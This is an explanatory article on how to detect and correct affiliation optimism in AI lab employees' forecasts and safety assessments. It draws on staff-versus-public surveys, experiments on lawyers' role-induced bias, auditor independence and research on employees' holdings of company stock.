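# Correcting for affiliation optimism in AI lab staff forecasts and safety self-assessments

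## What affiliation optimism means and how it differs from inside knowledge

Affiliation optimism is the tendency of people who belong to an organisation to judge it and its products more favourably than the facts warrant. It matters for artificial intelligence because a few companies build the most advanced models, and their employees are often the only people who have used the newest ones or read the internal test results. So governments, investors and researchers ask those employees how safe the models are, what they can do and how soon better ones will come. The employees' inside knowledge informs their answers, but so may their salaries, shares and friendships at the company, and nobody can tell from an answer alone how much each affected it.

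### One question, two sets of answers

In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked its own staff and a sample of US adults whether AI would be able to make a Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2030. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of the staff and 39% of the adults expected it would. Park (2026) gives the sample sizes as 1,334 employees and 10,980 adults in the Korean-language summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*.

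The employees had been seeing evidence at work that most adults had never seen, so the numbers don't establish that they believe in AI because they sell it, though that may be the right explanation. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that by that August AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) were doing six hours of interactive work for every hour an employee worked. The company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. For most other people AI is, in the words of Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), "a more clever Google search".

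Park also notes that the two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now but disagreed about the future. If the staff were just promoting their product, one would expect them to rate today's models higher too. This is only weak evidence of candour, though, because anyone can check a claim about today's models, and wishful thinking is easier when nobody can check yet.

The 52-point gap may overstate the disagreement because it compares how many people answered yes, not how likely they thought the discovery was. If every employee thought it 55% likely and every other adult thought it 45% likely, a yes-or-no question would show 100% against 0%. The answer options also differed. Adults could choose "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues left those answers out. Staff had no such option, though they could skip a question. If 21% of adults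 chose "don't know" on the Nobel question, counting them all as doubters would lower the public figure from 39% to 31%, and counting them all as believers would raise it to 52%. The gap could therefore be anywhere from 39 to 60 points.

In the same survey, Sacher and colleagues also asked people what share of their own working time AI could cover by 2030. Employed adults averaged 28% and staff averaged 75%. These answers are even harder to interpret, because a nurse and a programmer are forecasting for different jobs and could give different answers even if they agreed completely about AI.

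### What goes into the gap

The affiliation gap is the measured difference between the answers of a company's staff and those of other people, whatever its cause. One can write it as a sum:

affiliation gap = inside information + selection effect + socialization effect + reporting effect + differences in how people understood the question

Inside information is the part of the gap between staff's and outsiders' answers that comes from relevant facts only staff know. In principle, one could measure it by showing outsiders those facts and seeing how much their answers change. The selection effect arises because people with certain views are more likely to join or stay, so staff would have differed from outsiders even before their first day. The socialization effect is the change in views that working at the company causes, beyond the effect of the facts people learn there.

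The reporting effect is the difference between what people believe and what they say when asked. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) says that he speaks only for himself and that, before publishing the post, he showed it to the communications teams of both Anthropic and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research. This may not have changed the post, but writers who know an employer will read their text have a reason to choose their words carefully.

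Differences in how people understand a question can move their answers by decades. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reports that AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median 50% chance that AI would do every task better or more cheaply than humans by 2047. They gave only a 20% chance that AI could automate every occupation by 2079, even though occupations are made up of tasks. Even people who run surveys professionally can misunderstand questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which presents a standing panel of AI experts, had to be corrected after publication because it misreported the answers to a question that asked panellists to predict other people's judgements.

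Affiliation bias is the part of the gap that is error caused by joining, belonging to or depending on the company. The definition includes joining because a company that attracts enthusiasts will have an over-optimistic average even if the job changes nobody's mind. But selection doesn't always cause error. People who joined a lab years ago because they expected rapid progress were correct about that progress.

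In a hypothetical case, staff at a lab give their next model a 70% chance of passing a hard engineering test by the summer, while outsiders give it 40%. The gap may reflect inside knowledge if the staff have watched an early copy of the model pass most of the test, but affiliation optimism is more likely if they know little more than newspapers have reported.

| Part of the gap, in percentage points | Staff have seen strong internal results | Staff know little more than the public |
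|---|---|---|
| Inside information | 22 | 4 |
| Selection effect | 3 | 10 |
| Socialization effect | 2 | 8 |
| Reporting effect | 1 | 5 |
| Understanding of the question | 2 | 3 |
| Affiliation gap | 30 | 30 |

If the selection, socialization and reporting effects are all error here, affiliation bias is 6 points in the first version and 23 in the second. An outsider who could see the split between information and bias should move from 40% to 62% in the first version, but only to 44% in the second. In real surveys nobody sees the split. It isn't exact either, because an enthusiast may update more on the same internal result than a sceptic would. The share credited to information then depends on which effect the analyst removes first.

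Staff and outsiders can give the same rating even when loyalty biases the staff. Suppose staff know about failed safety tests that would lower an outsider's rating by 15 points if the outsider knew about them, and loyalty raises the staff's own rating by 15. The two groups then agree, but the staff's rating is still 15 points too high.

Whether lab staff seem optimistic also depends on whom they are compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours: 2037 from the public, 2030 from AI experts, and 2028 from superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting events). A lab employee who said 2029 would look rash compared with the public but slightly cautious compared with the superforecasters.

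AI company employees sometimes make much the same forecasts as other people. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) compared them with economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public, and found that differences between the groups were small next to the disagreements within them. The median respondent in every group forecast US economic growth of 2.5% a year. The Anthropic survey, by contrast, produced growth rates for 2030 of 17.1% for the median employee and 5.4% for the median adult. Different companies and dates may partly explain the contrast, but the main reason is probably the method. Karger and colleagues asked people for a growth rate, while Sacher and colleagues calculated one by putting people's answers about things like time savings into an economic model. The people who gave those answers may not believe the resulting growth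 rate.

### Which answer flatters the employer

Affiliation optimism is affiliation bias in the employer's favor, so measuring it requires knowing which judgments make the employer look good. This is easy for safety, since a company looks better when its models look safe.

The direction of the bias is harder to predict for estimates of capability. High capability makes a product look good, so sales staff have a strong incentive to see it. But AI companies also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that they have said will trigger further safeguards or analysis. When a model comes close to such a threshold, for instance in its ability to help someone build a biological weapon, a low estimate benefits the company because it allows a sooner and cheaper release. Bias toward an employer could therefore lead the same employee to overrate a model in a sales meeting and underrate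 it in a safety review.

It helps to decide which direction favors the employer on each question before looking at any answers. Affiliation optimism is then *d* times the bias, where *d* is +1 if a higher number is better for the employer and −1 if a lower number is. For example, if loyalty leads staff to estimate a model's score on a dangerous-capability test at 40 when a sound test gives 50, the bias is −10. A lower score is better for the employer, so *d* is −1 and the optimism is +10.

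The word "optimistic" is misleading when applied to timelines. An early date for advanced AI flatters the company by implying that its work is succeeding, but many people who give early dates fear the result. Amodei (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief executive in *The Adolescence of Technology*, said that humanity is "about to be handed almost unimaginable power" and devoted the essay to the dangers. Axios describes many people who build AI as worried that it could severely damage or destroy humanity. More than half of the AI researchers in a survey covered by Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In the Anthropic survey, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and Sacher and colleagues found the link about equally strong among staff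 and US workers.

Insiders who express fear aren't necessarily candid, because a warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises its power. 80,000 Hours lists the incentive to hype among the weaknesses of company leaders' forecasts. Not all insiders fear what they expect, either. In an interview with Wiblin, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center described survey results in which AI experts were far more hopeful about the technology than the public was. Anyone who surveys staff therefore has to ask separately when advanced AI will arrive and whether it will be welcome.

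Forecasts of capabilities and of timelines can also diverge. Someone can expect rapid gains on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and still give a late date for human-level AI because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that, as one might expect, people who predicted human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark gains.

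### Three tests that separate bias from information

The most direct way to tell inside knowledge from affiliation optimism is to wait and compare staff's answers with what happened. Inside information should bring staff closer to the truth than outsiders, while bias should push them past it or away from it. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored several groups' forecasts against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public had predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower, while company leaders had mostly predicted slightly faster progress. On that record, the public's error accounts for a good part of the gap between its forecasts and the leaders'. But a single period of fast progress makes everyone who predicted fast progress look accurate, whatever their reasons. Outcomes also take time to arrive,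 and on safety, the outcome that settles the question may be a disaster.

Probabilistic forecasts can be checked for calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seventy of a hundred events given a 70% chance should occur, and about four in five 80% intervals should contain the true value. Todd checked five of his own formal forecasts and found that three outcomes fell inside his intervals and two fell outside, with both misses much too slow. If those had been 80% intervals and the questions had been independent, a perfectly calibrated forecaster would still miss at least two about 26% of the time. It also means little that both misses were in the same direction, since that would happen half the time if misses were equally likely in either direction.

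Affiliation bias shows up as errors that favor the company on questions where it has a stake, with no similar slant on other questions. Poor calibration alone doesn't establish it, because many people with no employer to favor are also overconfident.

The second test applies to claims about the present, which someone without a stake can check now by measuring the thing directly. In a survey by Sacher and colleagues, 59% of Anthropic staff who use AI at work said a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26% of US adults who use it at work. Timed trials on the same kinds of task could show whether the staff are right. A company's own counts are better evidence than impressions but weaker than independent measurement, because the company chose what to count, and eight times as much code doesn't necessarily mean eight times as much progress. The measurement also has to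 cover the same model as the claim, since a test of last spring's public release can't refute a claim about a model still in the lab.

The third test is to have the staff of two companies rate both. Suppose company A's staff give A's safety work 8 out of 10 and B's 6, while B's staff give both companies 7. A's staff put A ahead by 2 points, and B's staff put the companies level. If each group favours its own employer by the same amount, then A's real lead plus that amount is 2, and A's real lead minus that amount is 0, so the real lead and the favouritism are each 1 point. Subtracting one group's gap from the other's cancels the real difference between the companies, so the test works without knowing the true ratings.

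However, the test can't detect optimism that the whole industry shares, because that cancels out too. Inside information can also look like loyalty. If each company has a much better model that only its own staff have seen, both groups will rate their own employer higher for good reason. Asking only about released models, or about records that both groups can read, removes much of this problem.

### Outsiders have affiliations too

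Outsiders have ties of their own that may bias them. A professor may have built a career on methods that large AI models have displaced. A safety nonprofit raises money more easily when the danger looks large, and an organisation that evaluates models needs access from the labs. Karger and colleagues disclose that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for their research. Before joining Anthropic, Carlsmith worked for that same funder, where he recalls his team investigating a set of hypotheses summarised as "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". Park notes that Anton Korinek, a University of Virginia economist who worked on the Anthropic survey, also sits on the company's economic advisory council. 80,000 Hours points out that even forecasting sites seem to draw people with an unusual interest in AI.

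These ties don't show that anyone's answer is wrong. But any bias they cause would run in the opposite direction from affiliation optimism and widen the affiliation gap. An analyst who moves staff answers all the way to the outsiders' average may therefore only replace one group's bias with another's, and discard the staff's inside information as well.

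## Why people come to rate their employer favourably

How much to discount a favourable view of an employer depends on its cause. Selection, belonging, money and caution about speaking can all produce the same high rating, but each produces a different pattern of evidence. If AI companies simply attract enthusiasts, a recruit's answers need correcting from the first day, and a promise of anonymity won't help. If staff give more favourable answers because a manager might read them, anonymity could remove most of the error.

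### Optimists apply for the jobs

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a forecast as depending partly on what a person knows about AI and partly on unrelated traits, such as general optimism. People who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, so its members will forecast earlier dates than randomly chosen people would given the same facts. The same selection happens again when researchers decide whether to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks.

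This can happen even when the population as a whole has no bias. Suppose everyone knows the same facts, and each person's forecast for human-level AI is wrong by some number of years that reflects temperament alone. The errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 years, so for everyone who is ten years too early, someone else is ten years too late. Now suppose that only people more than one standard deviation too early join the field. They make up about 16% of the population, and their average error in standard deviations is

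φ(1) / (1 − Φ(1)) = 0.2420 / 0.1587 ≈ 1.53

where φ(1) is the height of the normal curve one standard deviation above the mean and Φ(1) is the share of people below that point. The joiners are about 15 years too early on average. None of them changed their mind on joining. The people whose late forecasts used to cancel out the early ones just stayed outside, and surveying more joiners won't bring them back.

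The forecasts of the 84% who stayed out are about 3 years too late on average, so a survey would find an 18-year gap between the two groups, of which 15 years are the insiders' error. AI Impacts similarly argues, without giving numbers, that outsiders should be somewhat too pessimistic, but that most of the bias should be among insiders because outsiders are a much larger group. A stricter filter increases the bias. With a cut-off at two standard deviations, joiners' forecasts would be almost 24 years too early. This is why one would expect AGI specialists to be more biased than AI researchers in general.

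Real recruitment selects for optimism much less strictly than this, since people also take jobs for the pay or because they can program. If optimism has a correlation of 0.3 with whatever decides who joins, and the top 16% still join, the bias falls to 0.3 × 15, or between 4 and 5 years.

AI Impacts used a collection of published AI predictions. The median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside AGI. AI researchers were also more optimistic than most outsiders, though that comparison rested on small and ambiguous samples. AI Impacts concedes that expertise could explain these differences and treats them as a rough upper limit on the bias, but its estimate of "decades" now looks too high. Todd scored past forecasts and found that AI has since moved faster than most experts expected, so some of the optimism that looked like temperament probably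 came from insight.

If selection fully explains their optimism, staff were as optimistic when they applied as they are now, and they are about as hopeful about rival labs as about their own. But people also select themselves out by leaving, which complicates comparisons over time. Suppose a lab hires 50 people who give a project an 80% chance of success and 50 who give it 40%, for an average of 60%. If half of the sceptics leave, the average rises to 67% although nobody has changed their mind. Comparing new staff with long-serving staff would then wrongly suggest that the job had made people more optimistic. Following the same people over time avoids this mistake.

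Safety teams may attract the opposite kind of person. Someone who takes a job preventing AI disasters probably thinks disasters are likelier than most people do, and by the same arithmetic safety staff will then be too pessimistic on average. Carlsmith, for instance, came to Anthropic from a team whose hypotheses about AI included "AI bad". Correcting everyone's answers by the company-wide average error can therefore make the safety staff's answers worse. If 900 employees put the chance of a serious accident 5 points too low and 100 safety staff put it 15 points too high, the average is 3 points too low, and adding 3 points to the safety staff's answers would leave them 18 points too high. Worried recruits also presumably join a lab they consider more careful than the others, so they may be too pessimistic about AI and still rate their employer too favourably.

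### Taking a side changes how people read the evidence

Comparing staff with outsiders can't show whether belonging to an organisation itself changes people's judgement, because the staff chose to belong. Research on lawyers has the same problem. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) points out that practising lawyers overrate their own side's chances, but that they may have picked the sides they believed in. Experimenters avoid this problem by assigning sides at random.

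*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) reports an experiment based on a road accident. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design. Two participants read the same 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both knew they had the same testimony. Before negotiating a settlement, each guessed how much a judge with the same file had awarded, and earned a dollar if the guess was within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560.

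In an earlier run of this case with 160 students, those playing the motorcyclist guessed an award of $38,953 on average, and those playing the driver guessed $24,426. Each side missed the real award by several thousand dollars in its own favour. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff used the case again in *Creating Convergence* (1997), with business students whose grades depended on the outcome. Among the 26 pairs who negotiated without doing an exercise first, the two sides' guesses differed by $21,783 on average, or about 70% of the award.

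The 1995 experiment also varied when people learned their role. Some knew it before they opened the file, while others learned it only after they had read the file and made their guesses. Pairs who knew their roles from the start more often failed to settle, which suggests that much of the bias enters during reading. Autor explains that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate after making it. If that holds at AI companies, staff should be fairer about evidence they studied before they joined than about test results they first saw as employees.

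The timing effect may be small, though. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much weaker effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well competing hypotheses fit the data, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect on settlements. They still count the replication as a success, partly because participants' weighing of the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the link between knowing their role and failing to settle.

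The bias has also appeared in other settings, and Spamann's experiment shows that it can arise quickly and without a financial stake. At two leading US law schools, 391 students held a mock Supreme Court hearing on an insider-trading case, with one student in each group arguing for the government, one for the defendant and one acting as judge. Afterwards they predicted in an anonymous survey who would win. About 50% of those who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued for the defendant and 40% of the judges. Most of the students had received their roles less than 40 minutes earlier, and they had no client or fee. Reminding them to answer as neutral observers had no detectable effect.

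Students who had known their role for five days were no more biased than those who had known it for half an hour. This result doesn't support the idea that loyalty has to build up over years, though the estimate is imprecise and could have missed a real effect of time. Spamann notes that the 30-point difference is consistent with 70% of the students having no bias at all.

Professional training doesn't seem to prevent this bias. *More Than a Feelin'*, a law journal article on settlement decisions, reports that psychological experts who believed the prosecution had hired them gave higher risk scores than other experts did on the same facts. Their task is closer to a safety evaluator's work than a mock trial is. *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glöckner, 2013) describes a study in which participants investigated a university cheating case for either the university or the student. They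 favoured their own side despite instructions to be fair and objective.

People in these experiments apparently believed their answers, rather than knowingly slanting them out of loyalty. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested this by collecting both public statements and private judgements, with clear incentives to be objective in private. Affiliation with an interested party biased both in much the same way.

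If belonging has the same effect at AI companies, the bias should appear soon after someone joins, persist when answers are anonymous, and favour the person's own employer over similar rivals. It should be largest where the evidence is ambiguous. But the size of the effect in a courtroom exercise is a poor guide to its size in an AI lab, because a lawyer's job is to argue for one side and an engineer's job often includes finding faults in the product.

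### Auditors and the build-up of small concessions

Auditors are a closer comparison, since they judge a company's claims while depending on that company for income. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues wrote *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006) after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. American companies choose and pay the firms that check their accounts, often hire the individual auditors later, and at the time also bought large amounts of consulting from those firms. By 1999, services other than auditing brought in 70% of the major accounting firms' profits.

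Moore and colleagues argue that unconscious bias is far more common than deliberate corruption. People with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and look harder for flaws in the evidence against it. This could distort a safety assessment without anyone making a false statement. In a made-up example, a model fails 20 of 100 tests, and a quarter of both the passed and the failed tests have flaws that justify discarding them. The staff recheck only the failures and discard the 5 flawed ones, so they report 15 failures in 95 tests, or 16%. Had they also rechecked the passes, they would have discarded 20 of those and reported 15 failures in 75 tests, which is the original 20%.

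Moore and colleagues also describe how leniency could escalate. In the first year, an auditor lets a borderline practice pass. In the second, the client goes slightly too far, and objecting would mean explaining why last year's practice was acceptable. By the third, the auditor is approving a clear violation in the hope that the client will fix it, and by the fourth, both are hiding what they did. If this account is right, employees who approved an AI company's last risky release should be more lenient about the next one than equally loyal colleagues who had no part in the decision. Loyalty alone wouldn't explain that difference.

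The four-year story is a hypothesis, however, and the evidence from real audits is mixed. Several studies cited by Moore and colleagues found that audit quality fell the longer an auditor had worked with a client. Findings conflict on whether consulting fees bias auditors, and the evidence that fear of losing a client makes audits worse is only indirect. Much of the argument relies on laboratory experiments, including the one about the motorcycle accident.

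Internal watchdogs don't fully solve the problem either. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had a Professional Standards Group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but the firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. An AI company with a strong safety team could fail in the same way if its executives can ignore the team.

### Shares, salaries and careers

AI companies often pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to buy them, so employees get richer when the company does well. Equity gives them little reason to lie in an anonymous survey, because a gloomy answer won't move the share price, but it does give them a reason to hope the company will do well, and hope can affect what they believe. In a study that Babcock and colleagues describe, people judged how much someone should earn for 10 hours of work if a person who worked 7 hours got $25. Their average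 answer was $35.24 when they had worked the 10 hours themselves and $30.29 when someone else had.

If money causes the bias, the bias should grow with the size of a person's stake, and outside investors should show it too. A correlation between staff shareholdings and optimism wouldn't prove that money is the cause, because optimists choose to hold more shares. A better test would compare people in similar jobs who received different amounts of equity for reasons unrelated to their optimism, such as joining just before or just after the company changed its pay scheme.

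An employee's career prospects depend less on the company's success than on the goodwill of particular managers. Someone who wants a promotion, or a reference in a small industry, has reason to avoid being the person who delayed a launch. Moore and colleagues point out that an accounting firm may benefit from a reputation for honesty while an individual partner's career depends on keeping one client happy. They add that the penalty for speaking up is immediate and fairly certain, while the penalty for staying quiet may never arrive. An engineer who doubts a safety result the week before a release could be in the same position.

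### What staff feel able to say

Even an employee with an accurate view may give a more favourable one in public, or say nothing. Confidentiality terms can forbid staff from describing the internal results that would support a worry, so they can state the worry but not the evidence for it, while the company can publish the results that support a favourable view. Silence alone can make staff seem less worried than they are. If four of ten employees are worried and two of those four keep quiet, the public hears from eight people, two of whom (25%) are worried, when the true share is 40%.

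The clearest accounts of this pressure come from people who had left or were in dispute with their employer. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had told departing staff they could lose shares they had already earned unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth as a result. After the report, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares and released former staff from the terms.

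The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight and that confidentiality agreements kept staff from raising concerns with anyone outside the companies. Some feared retaliation, and six of the thirteen didn't give their names. Carlsmith described a milder constraint, saying he had shown his post to Anthropic's communications team before publishing it.

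People with a complaint are more likely to sign such a letter, so it can't be used to estimate how common the pressure is. It also concerns what staff are allowed to say, not what they believe. Staff may be poor judges of their own bias. Moore and colleagues note that doctors firmly deny that drug companies' gifts affect their prescribing, despite ample evidence that they do. An accountants' representative told US regulators in 2000 that the profession "would never be influenced" by its own financial interests. An AI researcher who reports feeling no pressure may likewise be sincerely mistaken.

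A reporting effect should shrink when the same people answer anonymously, or when they leave and their legal restrictions end, whereas sincere bias should mostly remain. In the 2010 experiment on public and private judgements, most of the bias was sincere, but the participants had no careers or shares at stake, so the reporting effect at an AI company could well be larger.

### Quick feedback can keep people accurate

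People with these motives can still judge accurately. An engineer may badly want tonight's test run to succeed, but will see the result tomorrow, and after enough failures will probably start predicting them. Someone with money at stake also has more reason than a bystander to find out the truth. Lack of this kind of experience may partly explain why the newest hires were the most optimistic traders in Google's internal prediction markets.

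But experience corrects people only under certain conditions. Babcock and colleagues argue that disputants would have to lose in court many times before they blamed their own judgement rather than unfair judges. Telling people about the bias may not be enough either. Participants who learned of it expected it in their opponents but seemed to think themselves immune.

Employees learn to correct their optimism faster when they often make forecasts they can check. Suppose an employee keeps giving 70% chances to events that happen only 55% of the time. It takes about 37 outcomes before the shortfall reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out bad luck. That would take about nine months with one forecast a week, but 37 years for someone who forecasts only each year's new flagship model. Staff should therefore be more reliable about next week's test run than about the arrival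 of human-level AI or the chance of a catastrophe, where they may never get to apply what they learned to a second forecast.

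## What employees' investment in their employer's stock shows

Employees who overrate their company when investing can lose their pensions, a risk they don't face when answering a survey. Economists have therefore studied how much of their savings employees put into their employer's shares. Most of the data come from 401(k) plans, the retirement accounts that many American employers run, where workers choose from a menu of investments that sometimes includes the employer's stock.

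### Wages and savings can fall together

Buying shares in your own employer is usually a mistake even if the company is good, because you already depend on it for wages. Suppose two workers at the same company each have $100,000 in savings and earn $60,000 a year. The company goes bankrupt, and both lose $30,000 in pay during six months out of work. The first worker had put all the savings into the company's shares and loses $130,000 in total. The second had bought an index fund, which holds small amounts of hundreds of companies, and loses the $30,000 plus perhaps a few hundred dollars.

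Investors normally demand a higher return for taking risk, but they don't get one for a risk they could avoid by diversifying. Meulbroek's *Company Stock in Pension Plans* (2002) estimates that poor diversification costs employees who hold their employer's stock an average of 42% of the stock's market value. Enron's staff lost much more when the company went bankrupt in 2001, since its shares had made up 62% of the assets in its 401(k) plan at the end of 2000, according to NBER's *The Purchase of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (2003).

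People who buy the shares anyway may expect unusually high returns, because they are optimistic or have inside information. They may also underrate the risk, or not be thinking about returns at all.

### Employees buy after the price has risen

The best-known study is Shlomo Benartzi's *Excessive Extrapolation and the Allocation of 401(k) Accounts to Company Stock* (2001), which compared 142 large US companies using data from 1993. It examined discretionary contributions, the money that employees decide how to invest. Employees put 10.37% of this money into company stock at the companies whose shares had done worst over the previous ten years, and 39.70% at those whose shares had done best.

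Shares in the enthusiastic employees' companies did not go on to do better than the others, which suggests that the employees' enthusiasm did not come from knowing something good about their companies. Benartzi concluded that employees had expected past gains to continue, although past returns are a very poor guide to future ones.

Employees were probably reacting to recent returns when they chose their allocations, however, rather than studying ten years of prices. Huberman and Sengmueller (2004), in *Performance and Employer Stock in 401(k) Plans*, followed 153 plans for up to eight years and found that people responded only to returns from the past two or three years. Very old returns look influential in a snapshot of all employees because many choose an allocation once and leave it alone, so someone who last chose nine years ago was reacting to the prices of that time. Employees also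 moved money into company stock after good years but didn't move it out after bad ones, and they paid no apparent attention to the shares' volatility.

*Employees' Investment Decisions about Company Stock* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2004) uses records for 94,191 individuals at three companies. New members of the companies' savings plans put more into company stock if it had beaten the market over the previous year, and so did existing members who changed their contributions. But when members moved money they had already saved, they tended to sell company stock after good returns, although this effect was statistically clear only for rises in the market as a whole. An analyst who saw only the contributions would therefore call these employees optimistic after a good year, even though their transfers might suggest caution.

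In these data, people who had worked at the company longer before enrolling put only slightly more into its stock. This might reflect growing loyalty, but Choi and colleagues point out that people who enrol late may just know less about investing.

### From a shareholding to a belief

One can work backwards from a shareholding to the return that would justify it. In a standard model of investment,

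share of savings = expected excess return / (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more per year the person expects from the stock than from a safe asset such as government bonds. Variance is the square of the stock's volatility, which measures how widely its yearly returns vary. Risk aversion is a number for how much extra return the person wants in exchange for risk, and 3 is a moderate value. With a volatility of 40%, which is plausible for a single company, the variance is 0.16, and Benartzi's two groups come out as follows:

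worst past returns: 0.1037 × 3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.05, or 5% a year

best past returns: 0.3970 × 3 × 0.16 ≈ 0.19, or 19% a year

So employees of the best performers invested as if they expected their company's stock to return 14 percentage points a year more than employees of the worst performers expected from theirs. Huberman and Sengmueller's data make it very unlikely that inside information justified a difference this large. In their sample, putting an extra 10 percentage points of contributions into company stock was associated with no difference in the stock's return the next year, give or take about 1 point. For the 29-point gap in contributions between Benartzi's groups, that margin allows a real difference in returns of less than 3 points.

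The model simplifies a lot by assuming that people choose freely between one stock and a safe asset, that they split their savings the same way as their contributions, and that they all dislike risk equally. Allowing them to hold an index fund as well changes the results only a little. If the fund has a volatility of 16% and the company's shares move in line with it on average, the two groups expect their employer to beat the fund by about 4% and 16% a year. Including wages, which the model leaves out, makes the implied beliefs more extreme. If an employee's future pay behaves like extra company shares worth 20% of their savings, putting 39.70% into the stock makes sense only if they expect about 29% a year from it.

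The weakest assumption is that employees know how risky the shares are. *The Law and Economics of Company Stock in 401(k) Plans* (Benartzi, Thaler, Utkus and Sunstein, 2007) uses survey evidence to argue that employees underestimate the risk. The fund manager Vanguard (2026) also reports that most plan members think company stock is safer than a diversified share fund. If employees of the best-performing companies believed the volatility was 20% instead of 40%, their 39.70% allocation would imply an expected excess return of 4.8%. That is about the same as for employees of the worst performers, so beliefs about risk could explain the whole difference between the groups.

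Employees who underrate the risk of their employer's stock may still be showing affiliation optimism, because underrating the risk is also a favorable view of the employer. But they could also misunderstand diversification, in which case they would make the same mistake about any single company they knew well.

### Buying without a belief about returns

Employees may also hold company stock because their employer put it in their accounts. Many employers match their workers' 401(k) contributions, and some pay the match in their own shares. Choi, Laibson and Madrian (2005) note that the match typically stays in employer stock even when employees are free to move it. In Vanguard's 2025 data, company stock made up 19% of assets in plans where the employer contributed stock, and 6% in plans where the stock was offered but the employer contributed cash.

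The match itself accounts for some of that difference, but employees also seem to treat a match in company stock as investment advice. Nellie Liang and Scott Weisbenner studied 994 companies from 1991 to 2000. According to NBER's summary, employees who received their match in company stock also put more of their own money into it, although anyone trying to spread risk would have put in less.

Liang and Weisbenner also found that the data were consistent with people dividing their money evenly among the investment options offered. Company stock would then get 10% of the money if there were ten options and 25% if there were four. Under the formula above, these shares imply expected excess returns of about 5% and 12% a year. An employer that cut the number of options from ten to four, keeping its own stock, could therefore more than double its staff's apparent optimism.

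Familiarity and loyalty are harder to separate from optimism. Cohen (2009), in *Loyalty-Based Portfolio Choice*, compared employees of stand-alone companies, who can invest directly in the business they work for, with employees of conglomerates, who have to buy shares in all the unrelated divisions too. The stand-alone employees put about 23% into company stock, compared with 13% for the conglomerate employees. Cohen attributes the difference to loyalty and estimates that this loyalty costs employees nearly 20% of their retirement income.

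Cohen, like Benartzi, found that employees' 401(k) contributions didn't predict returns. This counts against the explanation that employees of a stand-alone company buy its stock because they have more useful information, their knowledge of the business being more relevant to the share price. But loyalty needn't involve a false belief either. A person can buy the company's shares as a fan buys a football club's, without expecting to make money, and still give an accurate forecast when asked.

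Colleagues copy each other as well. *Learning from Coworkers*, a study of share purchases at US companies, found a strong relationship between employees' decisions to take part and those of their coworkers. A thousand employees buying the stock is therefore much weaker evidence than a thousand independent judgements would be.

### Some purchases did predict returns

Retirement accounts may be a bad place to look for inside information, because people rarely think about them. Employee stock purchase plans, which let staff buy shares at a discount, require a more active decision. The discount is most often 15%, and many plans apply it to the lower of the prices at the start and end of a period of several months. Babenko and Sen (2010), in *Do non-executive employees have information?*, collected data on 411 large US companies with such plans from 2002 to 2007. Each June they sorted the companies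 into four groups by how many shares employees had bought relative to the total number of shares. After adjustment for standard risk factors, stocks in the group with the most buying then outperformed those in the group with the least by 0.75% a month, or 9% a year.

That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 1.5% to 16.5% a year. But other results also suggest that employees had valuable information about their companies. Companies whose employees bought more stock were less likely to correct their published accounts later or to break a run of rising earnings. The link between purchases and returns was stronger at small companies and at those that few outside analysts followed, where employees would have the largest advantage over other investors. Babenko and Sen's *Do Nonexecutive Employees Have Valuable Information?* (2016), the published version, reports a 10% difference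 in returns in the year after purchase.

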